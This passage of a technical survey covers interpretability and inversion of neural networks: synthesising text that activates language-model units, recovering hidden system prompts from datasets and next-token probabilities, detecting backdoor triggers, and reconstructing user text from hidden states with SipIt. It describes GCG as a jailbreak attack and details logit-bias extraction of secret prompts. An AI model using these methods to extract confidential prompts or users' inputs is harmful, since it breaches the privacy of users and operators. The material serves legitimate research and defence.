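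The theorem is therefore weaker than it may sound, for two reasons. It requires predictions for every possible input, including noise, while most users care only about natural images. And although it covers trained networks, the proof relies on training data chosen to make the awkward function the right answer. Whether training on photographs tends to produce units that people can interpret correctly is an open question. The theorem does favour visualisation in one respect, because it assumes the search finds the global maximum, while a real search may find only a local one.

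Preliminary evidence suggests that units that behave more like linear functions are easier to understand. For 84 units, Geirhos and colleagues started searches from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the direction of the gradient changed from one step to the next. People had predicted activations more accurately for units where it changed less, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But the relation held only for the beginning of the search, and another measure of linearity showed no relation.

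### Working back from an image to its objective

The theorem leaves out how each unit's value would change if the image changed slightly. Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, use this information to work out what a visualisation was meant to show. They give the example of a picture of stripes that activates a stripe detector and a cross detector equally. The activations alone do not show which detector the picture represents. But replacing the stripes with crosses would activate the cross detector more, while the stripe detector is already at its peak.

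Their method, inverse feature visualisation, starts from an image that a search has produced and looks for the combination of units that the search was maximising. In the simplest case, the objective is a weighted sum of the units' values,

w1·y1 + w2·y2 + …

where the weights w form a vector of length 1. At a maximum, the gradient of this sum is zero. Let J be the matrix that has one row for each unit, containing the derivatives of that unit's value with respect to the image. The weights must then satisfy

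wᵀ·J = 0

Suppose an image has two pixels and the rows for two units are (1, 2) and (−2, −4). Twice the first row plus the second is zero, so the search was maximising a mixture that gave the first unit twice the weight of the second. The units' activations could still be equal, or the second unit's could even be twice the first's.

A real search stops slightly short of the maximum, so the gradient is not exactly zero. Reinbold and Westermann therefore choose the weights that make the gradient as short as possible. These weights are the left singular vector of J with the smallest singular value, which is a column of U in the earlier notation. Computing them takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass per unit, with no search. The full method uses the same principle with a different matrix to handle objectives that reward images for activating the units in the desired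 proportions.

A unit that is inactive on every image always has a gradient of zero, so it would seem to explain any picture. Reinbold and Westermann examine many sample visualisations to find such units, and combinations of units that behave the same way, and then exclude them. The sign of the answer is also ambiguous, because the gradient is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

The researchers applied the method to two image classifiers, one of them GoogLeNet, and to a network that sharpens computer-generated pictures of three-dimensional data. The method can recover the objective that a visualisation search used to produce an image, but they left extending it to arbitrary images for later work. An ordinary photograph usually doesn't maximise any combination of units, because a layer has far fewer channels than the image has pixels. The formula still returns the best available weights,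 but they may not mean anything.

### Curve detectors and other evidence

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm what a unit does. Its advocates had said something similar. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that visualisation would never be fully satisfactory by itself, and recommended combining it with other tools, including real photographs.

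Photographs have weaknesses too. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the EnergyDPS sampler, point out that if one keeps every image above an activation threshold, many may be only just above it. In a two-dimensional simulation, they compared this cut-off with their own smoother weighting at the same average activation. At the highest activation tested, 1.9% of the samples above the cut-off were within a narrow margin of it, compared with 0.8% for the smoother weighting. Both shares are small, so the simulation illustrates the effect but does not show that it seriously distorts the choice of real photographs.

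Olah, Cammarata and colleagues assembled much broader evidence in 2020 for a group of GoogLeNet units that they called curve detectors. They thought that each unit responds to curves of a particular orientation, and supported this in seven ways:

1. Visualisations of the units show curves.
2. The photographs that activate a unit most contain curves of the expected orientation.
3. The units respond to artificial drawings of curves, but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
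4. When one rotates a photograph, the activation of one unit falls and that of the unit for the next orientation rises.
5. The weights leading into a unit show how it combines simpler features into a curve.
6. Later units that use its output detect things with curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. An artificial circuit with weights set by hand, following the same design, also detects curves.

Most of this evidence does not depend on maximising the unit's activation. The drawings and rotated photographs show how a unit responds between its extremes. The theorem implies that a visualisation cannot guarantee this. The fifth and sixth kinds of evidence come from the network's weights, where a fooling circuit would also be visible. The visualisation was still useful for deciding which drawings to make and what to look for in the weights.

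Curves are unusually convenient for this because a researcher can draw them at any angle and describe them with a formula. Doing the same for a unit that responds to dogs' heads, or to cats, foxes and cars together, would be much harder. Borowski and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues suggesting that easily understood units may matter less to a network than other units. If so, the units researchers can explain most thoroughly may not be the most useful for understanding the network's decisions.

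## Synthesising text that activates a language model (2023–2026)

Searches for preferred images change pixels by small amounts, but text cannot be changed gradually. A language model receives text as tokens from a fixed list and computes everything else from the tokens' embedding vectors. A unit's value has a gradient with respect to these vectors, but a small step along it usually leads to a vector that does not correspond to any token.

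Suppose each embedding is a single number e, the only tokens have embeddings 1, 2 and 4, and a unit's value is 4e − e². At token 1, the value is 3 and the gradient is 2, so a search with a step size of 0.1 moves to 1.2. Rounding to the nearest token then returns it to 1. The search could round only at the end, but real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the nearest token may be far from where the search stops. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites a 2018 attempt on BERT in which the rounded text could activate the unit only weakly.

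### Swapping one token at a time

The usual remedy is to use the gradient only for choosing which tokens to try. If g is the gradient at one position, replacing token u with token v changes the unit's value by approximately

(e_v − e_u) · g

One backward pass gives g at every position, which gives an estimate for every possible swap. A text of 12 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 600,000 possible swaps. The search then runs the model on some of the most promising ones and keeps the best. These runs are necessary because the estimates are reliable only for small steps, and a swap is not a small step. In the example above, the formula predicts a gain of 2 for token 2 and a gain of 6 for token 4, but token 2 raises the value by only 1 and token 4 lowers it by 3.

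Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) works on this principle. Zou and colleagues published GCG in 2023 as an attack that makes chatbots produce objectionable content.

### Fluent dreaming

A search that only maximises activation produces gibberish, so Thompson and colleagues subtract a penalty for unlikely text:

L(t) = f(t) − λ·C(t)

Here f(t) is the unit's value on the text t. C(t) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability that a language model gives each token based on the preceding ones. The penalty has the same role as R(x) in image searches. Image researchers had to approximate p(x), but a language model can compute the probability of a text directly.

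The best λ differs from unit to unit. The researchers' algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), therefore uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once:

1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens.
2. For each text, use the gradient to find the 512 most promising tokens at every position, and make 32 copies with one random swap from this selection.
3. From all 256 copies, keep the best one for each value of λ.
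4. Repeat this 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all the texts but one, which helps the search leave a local maximum.

This takes about 77,000 runs of the model, or 200 seconds on one graphics processor. It produces a series of texts that range from fluent to strongly activating.

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights. In one test, they searched for texts that would make the model predict "dog" as the next token, excluding any text that contained the word. The table gives the raw score of "dog" minus that of the next most likely token. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy, and is about 40 for a typical 12-token excerpt from the training data.

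| Text | Lead of "dog" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 91 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 |
| a string of word fragments and symbols | 4.62 | 18,840 |

They also studied a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases introducing an example, such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Using EPO, they found that the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations like "ie example, if" also activate it. At a similar level of fluency, EPO's texts activated the neuron more strongly than the best excerpts from 500 million tokens of training data, by 1 to 1.5 units, where the highest activation found was 10.2. However, many unrelated texts produce activations below about 5, so the label "example neuron" fits only its higher activations. EPO's texts also activated a neuron in layer 3 more strongly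 than the training data did, but the researchers could not work out what those texts had in common.

The outcome depends heavily on the starting text. In 60 runs on the layer-10 neuron, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2. The search can get stuck when an important word consists of two tokens. Swapping either token alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search never swaps the other.

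In a broader test, Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with real text on random directions in the activations of seven layers. EPO's texts reached higher values than the best excerpts from 100 million tokens of real text, but when they counted only the reasonably fluent EPO texts, the real excerpts did slightly better. Scanning real text also takes less compute for studying thousands of units, because one scan covers them all, while EPO has to start again for each unit.

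### Putting a dataset's hidden effect into words

Researchers have also used text optimisation to find out what a model might learn from a dataset. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning". They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these numbers could then acquire the same preference, although the numbers seem unrelated to animals.

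Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the instruction behind such a dataset. They keep the model's weights fixed and search for the system prompt s (the standing instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message) that makes the data most probable:

minimise over s: the average of −log p(y | x, s)

where x is a request in the dataset and y is the teacher's response. If the teacher had the prompt s*, the expected loss is a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the responses under s* and those under s. The divergence is zero for s*. It is positive for every other prompt if different prompts always lead to different output probabilities, which Hu and colleagues derive from a proof that a model's hidden states determine its prompt. In theory, then, the numbers identify the instruction. In practice,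 the dataset is a finite and filtered sample, and nobody knows how to search all possible prompts.

Their method, SALVE, first ignores the restriction to real tokens:

1. Replace the system prompt with 128 trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, and adjust them by gradient descent until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt. It often puts the effect of the vectors into words, but sometimes gives a generic answer such as "You are a helpful assistant".
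3. To make this more reliable, build the answer sentence by sentence. In each of 12 rounds, sample 16 continuations of each of the four best partial answers, test each candidate as a system prompt on 256 training examples, and keep the four with the lowest loss.

Gradient descent on embeddings works here because the model itself translates the vectors into text, so there is no need to round them to the nearest tokens.

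For the main test, the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and told the teacher to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Each method had five attempts per animal. GBDA searches over token probabilities instead of definite tokens, and LARGO is an earlier method that also asks the model to describe a soft prompt.

| System prompt | Loss on the dataset | Prompts that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| the teacher's own | 0.410 | – |
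| the model's default | 0.516 | – |
| found by GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| found by GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| found by LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 |
| found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |

GBDA's prompts fit the data almost as well as LARGO's, but they are gibberish, much like the fooling images of 2014. SALVE's loss is still higher than that of the teacher's own prompt, so the search did not find the best prompt.

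SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that hardly changed the student's preferences, as with two Llama-3 models. These students did pick up the preference when Hu and colleagues trained only their embeddings or added 16 meaningless tokens to their system prompts. The data therefore contained the information, but ordinary training had not passed it on to the students.

The method was much less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by adding a vector to its activations. No prompt had produced these data, so the theory does not guarantee that the best-fitting prompt names the animal. In about a third of the runs, the search tried a text that named the animal but discarded it for one with a lower loss. Recovered prompts can also contain invented details. One dataset consisted of real preference data selected to make models agree with users no matter what. The prompt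 SALVE recovered from it contained a promise never to say anything negative about people, followed by an irrelevant remark about carbs.

### Sampling texts with similar activations

EPO finds texts at the top of a unit's range, but one may also want to know what an ordinary activation contains. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, answer this by looking at all the inputs that produce nearly the same activation:

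{x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

Here z is the activation of interest, f(x) is the activation that the text x produces at the same place in the network, D is a distance and ε is a threshold. This set is called the ε-preimage. If all the texts in it have "John" as their subject and differ in everything else, the activation encodes the subject and nothing more. The ε-preimage resembles the inverse sets of image units, but applies to a whole vector of activations.

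There are too many possible texts to test, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder, a second language model that receives an activation and learns to reproduce the text that produced it. To get other texts as well, they add noise to the activation and make the decoder's output more random. They then run every proposed text through the original model and measure how far the resulting activation is from z.

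In one example, they trained a small two-layer transformer to count letters. Given "gcgmg|g:", it should answer 3, because "g" occurs three times before the bar. The trained model answered 99.5% of test inputs correctly. For D they used the Euclidean distance divided by the length of z, with ε = 0.1. The table describes the samples for an input with three "g"s.

| Where the activation comes from | What the samples within ε have in common |
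|---|---|
| the "g" after the bar, after the first attention layer | the letter is "g", but it occurs three times in some and four times in others |
| the same "g", after the fully connected layers that follow | the letter is "g" and occurs three times |
| the colon, after the second attention layer | the letter being counted occurs three times, but may be "c", "m" or another letter |

The samples suggest that the first layer counts the letter, the fully connected layers make the count more distinct, and the second layer passes on the count but little information about the letter. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing activations along the route with those from an input that differed in one letter. Replacing either the first attention layer's output at the "g" or the second layer's output at the colon accounted for the whole change in the answer. When the inputs differed more, the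 model also used cues from the letters' positions.

The choice of ε affects how detailed the conclusion is, but the different conclusions don't contradict one another. For another small model, which adds three-digit numbers, the researchers examined one part of the first attention layer for 550 + 737. Sums whose hundreds digits were 5 and 7, in that order, had a distance of 0.000. With the digits reversed, the distance was 0.009, and with a 5 and a 6 it was 0.073. At ε = 0.005 the activation seems to encode both digits and their order, at 0.05 only the digits, and at 0.1 it no longer distinguishes the 7 from a 6.

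The method also explained this model's mistakes in the first digit of the answer. In 256 + 147, for instance, the carry from the ones turns the 9 in the tens into 10, which raises the first digit from 3 to 4. The samples showed that information about the ones did not consistently reach the part of the model that predicts the first digit.

### Inputs the decoder never proposes

Running each sample through the original model guarantees that the accepted texts belong to the ε-preimage, but not that they represent all of it. If one kind of text makes up 1% of the decoder's output, 100 samples will miss it 37% of the time. If the decoder never produces it, more samples won't help. When texts are missed in this way, the activation seems to contain more information than it does. In the counting example, a decoder that produced only texts with "g" would have made it look as if the colon's activation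 still encodes the letter.

For the addition model, Huang and colleagues could check this directly. They computed the decoder's probability for all 810,000 possible sums, for eight activations, and found that every sum within ε had a reasonable chance of appearing. Nobody can do this for ordinary text. For GPT-2 small, the decoder learned from sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its samples can show which name a part of the model passes on in such sentences, but not what that part does with other text, such as computer code. Huang and colleagues also wrote texts that contradicted their interpretations, and these always fell outside the ε-preimage. These tests are useful evidence for the interpretations, but they cover only the exceptions that someone thinks of.

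*InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) extended the approach to models with up to 7 billion weights. It adds noise to the activations during training, because otherwise the decoder tends to memorise which text belongs to which activation. It also measures how often the samples share a given feature with the original text, instead of relying on inspection. On GPT-2 small, the average share of samples outside the threshold fell from 10.2% with InversionView to 3.5% with InverseScope, and the worst case fell from 60.5% to 31.7%. These figures measure whether the samples are valid, not how much of the set they cover, so a decoder that always returned the original text would score 0%.

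The researchers applied the method to Gemma-2-2B with prompts that give a few examples of a translation task and then a new word. The output of the attention layers began to encode the task around layer 13, but the new word only around layer 16. This may explain an earlier finding that only a few middle layers have activations that represent the task alone. The 2025 version worked reliably only on texts of a few dozen tokens. The ICML 2026 version of *InverseScope* reports results for models with up to 14 billion weights and for inputs unlike the training data. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also trains a decoder to turn an activation into text, and aims to make the decoder invent fewer details.

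### Training a model to write activating text

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, combine such a decoder with activation maximisation. They start with a copy of the model under study and train it to write text for a given direction v in the activations of one layer. It first learns from pairs of directions and texts, like the earlier decoders. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for

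s(v, x) = the largest value of cos(v, h_t(x)) over the tokens t

where h_t(x) is the original model's activation at token t. Most of the search takes place during training, so writing a text for a new direction is quick. EPO and GCG needed 280 and 82 times as much computing time per direction as writing 64 texts, not counting the training, and matched the directions less well.

With the average activation subtracted, a single text from the trained writer matched activations of Qwen3.6-27B with an average cosine similarity of 0.80. The best match in 10 million tokens of real text reached 0.60. Each doubling of the real text added about 0.025, so reaching 0.80 would take roughly 2.5 billion tokens if that rate held.

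The researchers also tested whether the writer could expose hidden behaviour. They trained small modifications that make the model produce certain words after a secret trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". Given the direction that detects the trigger, the writer named the trigger in 69% of its texts when it was an ordinary word, and in none when it was a three-digit code. The 69% comes from using whichever sign of the direction, v or −v, gave the better result, a choice that requires knowing the trigger already. With both signs together, the figure was 35%.

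The best of eight synthetic texts activated 89% of 512 sparse autoencoder features, and activated 31% of the 512 more strongly than anything in 10 million tokens of real text. But real text was more useful for describing the features. Descriptions based on real passages identified 71% of other passages that activate a feature, compared with 38% for descriptions based on synthetic texts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the synthetic texts, since the reward depends only on how well a single text matches. In the human studies of image networks, photographs were also more helpful than synthetic images.

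The trained writer never activated 6.5% of the features, even with 64 attempts each. It failed on 29% of the features that respond to lists and tables, but only 0.1% of those that respond to a topic. When the researchers showed a language model real passages that activate the missed features, it could write new passages that also activated them.

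## Recovering the exact prompt from a language model's hidden states (2023–2026)

Companies that offer a language model as a service often keep its system prompt secret. Some systems store a model's activations or send them between computers, on the assumption that nobody can read the text from them. Decoders such as InversionView's look for texts whose activations nearly match a given one, while the methods below try to recover the exact text that produced it.

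### Learning to invert next-token probabilities

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to recover the prompt from one such list of probabilities. For Llama 2, the list has 32,000 entries. They took the logarithms, cut the list into 42 pieces and fed these to T5, a pretrained text model with 222 million weights. They trained T5 on 2.33 million instructions, each paired with the probabilities it produced.

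Many services do not show the full list of token scores, but an attacker can still work it out if the service returns the highest-scoring token and lets users add a bias to any token's score. If a token's score is 3.2 below the top score, a bias of 3.1 changes nothing, while a bias of 3.3 makes the service return that token. The attacker can find the difference as precisely as they like by repeatedly halving the interval between a bias that is too small and one that is large enough, but has to do this for every token in the vocabulary.

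Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found that most of these queries are unnecessary. The model computes the score of token i as w_i·h, where h is the final hidden state (the last layer's vector of activations at the current position) and w_i is a vector of weights for that token. The softmax divides all the exponentiated scores by the same number, which cancels out when one subtracts two log-probabilities:

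log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j)·h

The differences between log-probabilities are therefore linear in h. If h has D numbers, D + 1 well-chosen probabilities contain all the information in the whole list. Suppose h has two numbers and three tokens have the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then h is (ln 6, ln 3), or about (1.79, 1.10). An attacker who doesn't know the weight vectors can recover h only up to a fixed linear transformation, but an inverter can be trained to work with the transformed h. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker needs an estimated 4,600 probabilities instead of all 100,277.

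Nazir and colleagues used the savings to record many distributions in a row while the model wrote its answer, because some parts of a prompt may affect the output only later. The table shows the percentage of prompts each method recovered exactly. The inverters were trained on instructions like those in the first row for each model, but not on the other two kinds of prompt.

| Model | Prompts | From one distribution (2023) | From 32 or 64 distributions (2025) |
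|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | instructions | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat | requests for code | 8.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | conversations with an assistant | 6.6% | 13.0% |
| Llama 2 | instructions | 26.6% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 | requests for code | 10.5% | 48.1% |
| Llama 2 | conversations with an assistant | 6.3% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | instructions | – | 32.6% |

The newer inverter recovered only 24.3% of the instructions given to Llama 2 Chat when it used a single distribution, so most of its advantage comes from the additional steps. For the original Llama 2, which has no chat training, asking the model for its prompt can work better than either inverter. The best of 20 handwritten requests made it repeat 61.5% of the code prompts and 64.5% of the conversation prompts, though Morris and colleagues picked that request after seeing the results. None of the requests recovered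 any prompt exactly from the chat model.

*PTP* (2026) works from a model's text responses. It collects text from the model, reverses the token order and trains an inverse model to predict the previous token. It accepts any prompt that leads to the observed response within a tolerance, much as InversionView does with activations, so many prompts can count as correct. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the French capital" may both lead to "Paris". A hidden state contains far more detail than a short answer and could in principle be different for every prompt.

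### Why different prompts lead to different states

In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this is almost certainly true of decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chat models. If the initial weights are random and training takes a finite number of gradient steps, then with probability one no two prompts within the context limit have the same final state at their last token.

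Image classifiers behave differently because their inputs are continuous and usually have many more dimensions than their outputs. A continuous function from a space to one of lower dimension always maps some different inputs to the same output. A language model's possible prompts are discrete and finite in number.

A unit that computes x1 + w·x2 gives the output 7 for a whole line of real-valued inputs, whatever w is. If both inputs must be digits from 0 to 9, there are only 100 possible pairs, and two of them can give the same output only if w is one of a limited number of fractions. A w drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of those fractions. With w = √2, for example, all 100 outputs are different.

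The proof for transformers follows the same idea:

1. A transformer's state is a real-analytic function of its weights, which means that near any setting of the weights a power series gives its exact value. Sums, products, exponentials and the usual activation functions all have this property. ReLU does not, because its slope jumps at zero.
2. For two prompts s and s′, let g(θ) be the squared distance between their final states when the weights are θ. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, such as a curve in a plane. The prompts therefore collide almost nowhere, unless they collide for all possible weights.
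3. One example is enough to rule out the exception. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, one can switch off every layer, so that the final state is just the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and choose these to be different. If the prompts differ only earlier, one can set an attention head to copy information from the first difference to the last position.
4. The number of prompts is finite. For GPT-2 it has more than 4,800 digits, but a finite number of sets of measure zero still has measure zero when combined. Random initial weights therefore avoid all the collisions with probability one.
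5. Training does not change this, because a gradient step cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without volume, except from a starting set that itself has measure zero.

The last step is not true of every loss function. With the loss θ²/2 and a step size of 1, gradient descent moves every starting point to exactly 0, so if 0 were a setting where prompts collide, training would always end there. A step can do this only where its Jacobian determinant, det(I − η∇²L), is zero. For a transformer this determinant is also real-analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues calculated that when all the weights are zero, it equals

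(1 − η²‖v‖²)^d

where d is the length of the state and v is the difference between the uniform distribution over tokens and the training target. This is positive for any step size η below 1, so the determinant is not zero everywhere, and by the same rule as in step 2 it is zero only on a set of measure zero.

The theorem covers ordinary gradient descent, with any choice of training batches. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which scales each weight's step separately, so the last part of the proof would need adapting. The activation functions are less of a problem, because all 18 models surveyed in the paper, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, use real-analytic ones.

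The proof also relies on the position vectors that models like GPT-2 add to their token embeddings. Llama and Mistral instead encode position by rotating the vectors that attention uses to compare tokens, so one kind of collision occurs whatever the weights are. If a prompt consists of one token repeated, attention averages identical vectors at every position, and the final state is the same whether the token appears once or ten times. In practice, these models normally receive a special start token before the prompt, which removes this collision.

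### From hidden states to output distributions

The proof concerns the final state, but users of a service see at most the probabilities computed from it. The model computes these by normalising the state and then applying the softmax, neither of which is invertible in general. In September 2026, Hu and colleagues sketched how to extend the theorem to the output distribution. They needed this extension to argue that a subliminal dataset identifies the teacher's prompt.

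The output distribution is also a real-analytic function of the weights, and the argument about training applies unchanged. Only the third step needs a new example, in which two prompts lead to different probabilities as well as different states. The earlier example can be adapted by setting one token's output weights to the first prompt's normalised state and another token's to the second prompt's, so that the two prompts have different most likely next tokens. Hu and colleagues describe the extension as an immediate consequence of the original proof, not a contribution of their own.

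In theory, a single exact next-token distribution is enough to identify the prompt. The learned inverter of 2025 uses up to 64 distributions and recovers about half of the prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, so its failures come from the difficulty of extracting the information they contain or from limited numerical precision. The theorem does not cover sampled answers, which reveal only the tokens the model chose.

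### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted two states as a collision if the distance between them was below 0.000001. They found no collisions in the six models or model families they tested. The table gives the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts for four of them.

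| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The last-layer figures are not entirely reliable, since the paper elsewhere gives different values at full precision, 1.274 for Llama and 1.136 for Mistral. Both sets of figures are far above the threshold. The distances grow with depth, but this alone does not mean that later layers separate prompts better, because doubling the length of every state would also double the distances.

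Randomly chosen prompts are unlikely to be very similar, so the researchers ran a second test on the ten prompts with the closest states, extending each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end.

Even hundreds of billions of pairs are a tiny sample of all possible prompts, so the experiments cannot replace the proof. They are more useful for estimating the size of the gaps, which the proof does not establish. In the example with digits and w = √2, the inputs (7, 0) and (0, 5) give 7 and about 7.07, which differ but both round to 7.

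### SipIt: testing one token at a time

Even when only one prompt fits a state, it can be hard to find, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^94 different 20-token prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid searching through them all with an algorithm called SipIt, which requires the states at every position in one layer and the model's weights up to that layer.

In a decoder-only model, the state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so once the earlier tokens are known, only the token at t is missing. SipIt runs the model on the known prefix plus each candidate token, accepts the candidate whose state matches the observed state, and moves to the next position. *DAGER*'s attack on gradients also extends a text one token at a time, with a similar check at each step.

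Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, with embeddings 1, 2 and 3. Each state is the current token's embedding plus half the previous state. The secret prompt is "b a c", and the attacker observes the states 2, 2 and 4.

| Position | Observed state | State if the token is a | If it is b | If it is c | Recovered token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | b |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | a |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | c |

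The observed state is 2 at both of the first two positions, but it stands for a different token at each because the prefixes differ. Recovery takes at most nine tests, while trying whole prompts could take 27. The last state alone would not have been enough to identify the prompt here, since "b c b" also ends in 4. This coincidence comes from the example's round numbers and would have probability zero with random embeddings.

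For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, SipIt needs at most T·V tests, or about a million for 20 tokens in GPT-2. The paper calls the algorithm linear-time because this bound is proportional to T. But each test runs the model, which takes longer for longer prefixes, so the actual time can grow faster than the number of tokens.

Gradient descent makes the search much shorter. SipIt puts a continuous vector in place of the missing token's embedding, adjusts it to bring the resulting state closer to the observed one, and then tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to that vector. The gradient affects only the order in which candidates are tested, so a poor gradient slows the search but cannot make the algorithm accept a token whose state doesn't match.

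On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds each. When it tried candidate tokens in random order, it was equally accurate but took 3,890 seconds. An adapted version of HardPrompts, an earlier method that uses gradients to optimise a whole prompt, recovered none of them in 6,133 seconds. On Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt tested about 0.22% of the vocabulary, or 280 candidates, for each token.

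SipIt recovered prompts of 100 random tokens in 107 seconds, compared with 129 to 146 seconds for ordinary sentences of the same length, so it does not depend on the text being plausible. The learned inverters have to guess at unfamiliar prompts and are often less accurate on them.

SipIt does not solve the harder problem of recovering a prompt from its final state alone. The theorem guarantees a unique answer in that case too, but checking the tokens one by one requires the intermediate states. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this problem to future work.

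### Committing to a token only at the end

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) uses the gradient differently from SipIt, which tests an actual token after every gradient step. Its method, tried on GPT-2 Small, keeps adjusting the continuous vector until the vector produces a state close enough to the observed one or the method runs out of steps. It then tests the tokens with the nearest embeddings and accepts the first that matches. If none matches, it takes the nearest token anyway. The table compares the two methods on the same 100 prompts of ten tokens.

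| Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates | 73% | 17.8 |
| up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates | 96% | 30.6 |
| SipIt | 100% | 0.65 |

SipIt was 27 to 47 times as fast, mainly because it stops as soon as it reaches the right token. In larger tests, the slower method recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts with the first setting and 97.5% of 200 prompts with the second. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates. But the second setting also doubles the number of steps, and in a separate test with 2,000 steps and only 2,000 candidates, the method recovered about 84%. With 10,000 candidates, it can test a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary at each position, so part of its success comes from trying many tokens rather than from the gradient.

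The method made most of its mistakes on common words such as "the", "and" and "of". Their embeddings are close to many others, so a small error in the continuous vector is enough to select the wrong word. Names, technical terms and numbers, which are often the most sensitive parts of a text, were easier to recover. One wrong token also affects everything after it, because the attacker tests later candidates with the wrong prefix.

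These errors are easy to detect without knowing the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered tokens through the model and added up the differences between the resulting hidden states and the observed ones. By the end of the prompt, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude. They present this as an advantage over SipIt, but SipIt has a similar safeguard because it accepts a token only if the state matches. If no token in the vocabulary produces a match, the attacker knows something has gone wrong.

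Both papers conclude that hidden states deserve the same protection as the text itself. Nikolaou and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 opinion in which the Hamburg data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data. That opinion concerned what weights retain from training data, whereas a hidden state comes from the text a user has just entered. Someone with the model and the hidden states at every position can recover that text word for word.

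### Finite precision, quantisation and noise

The theorem treats weights and states as real numbers with infinitely many digits, but computers store them with a limited number of bits. A final state of Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, which take up 131,072 bits even at 32 bits each. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,255 takes almost 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 7,800 tokens than possible states. Some of these prompts must therefore share exactly the same final state, and the model accepts prompts many times longer.

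The claim "almost surely injective" therefore cannot be literally true of this model's final states as a computer stores them. The counting argument does not show which prompts collide, and they may all be meaningless strings that nobody would enter. The argument also does not affect SipIt, which at each position only has to distinguish the tokens in the vocabulary.

Quantisation rounds a model's weights to save memory, which takes the model further from the theorem's assumptions. Rounded weights no longer come from a continuous distribution, so the probability of a collision need not be zero. Nikolaou and colleagues repeated their search with weights rounded to 8 and 4 bits and found no collisions.

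| Model | Smallest last-layer distance, 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

The paper reports that quantisation more than doubled the smallest distance. This is true of all three models at 8 bits, but only of Phi-4-mini at 4 bits. The distances could also have grown because quantisation made the state vectors longer, not because it separated the prompts better.

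SipIt also recovered all 50 test prompts from the 4-bit versions of Llama and Mistral, which the paper presents as evidence that SipIt can handle noise. The result tests this only if the attacker compares the observed states with those of a different version of the model, because an attacker who runs the same quantised model can reproduce the states with only small numerical differences.

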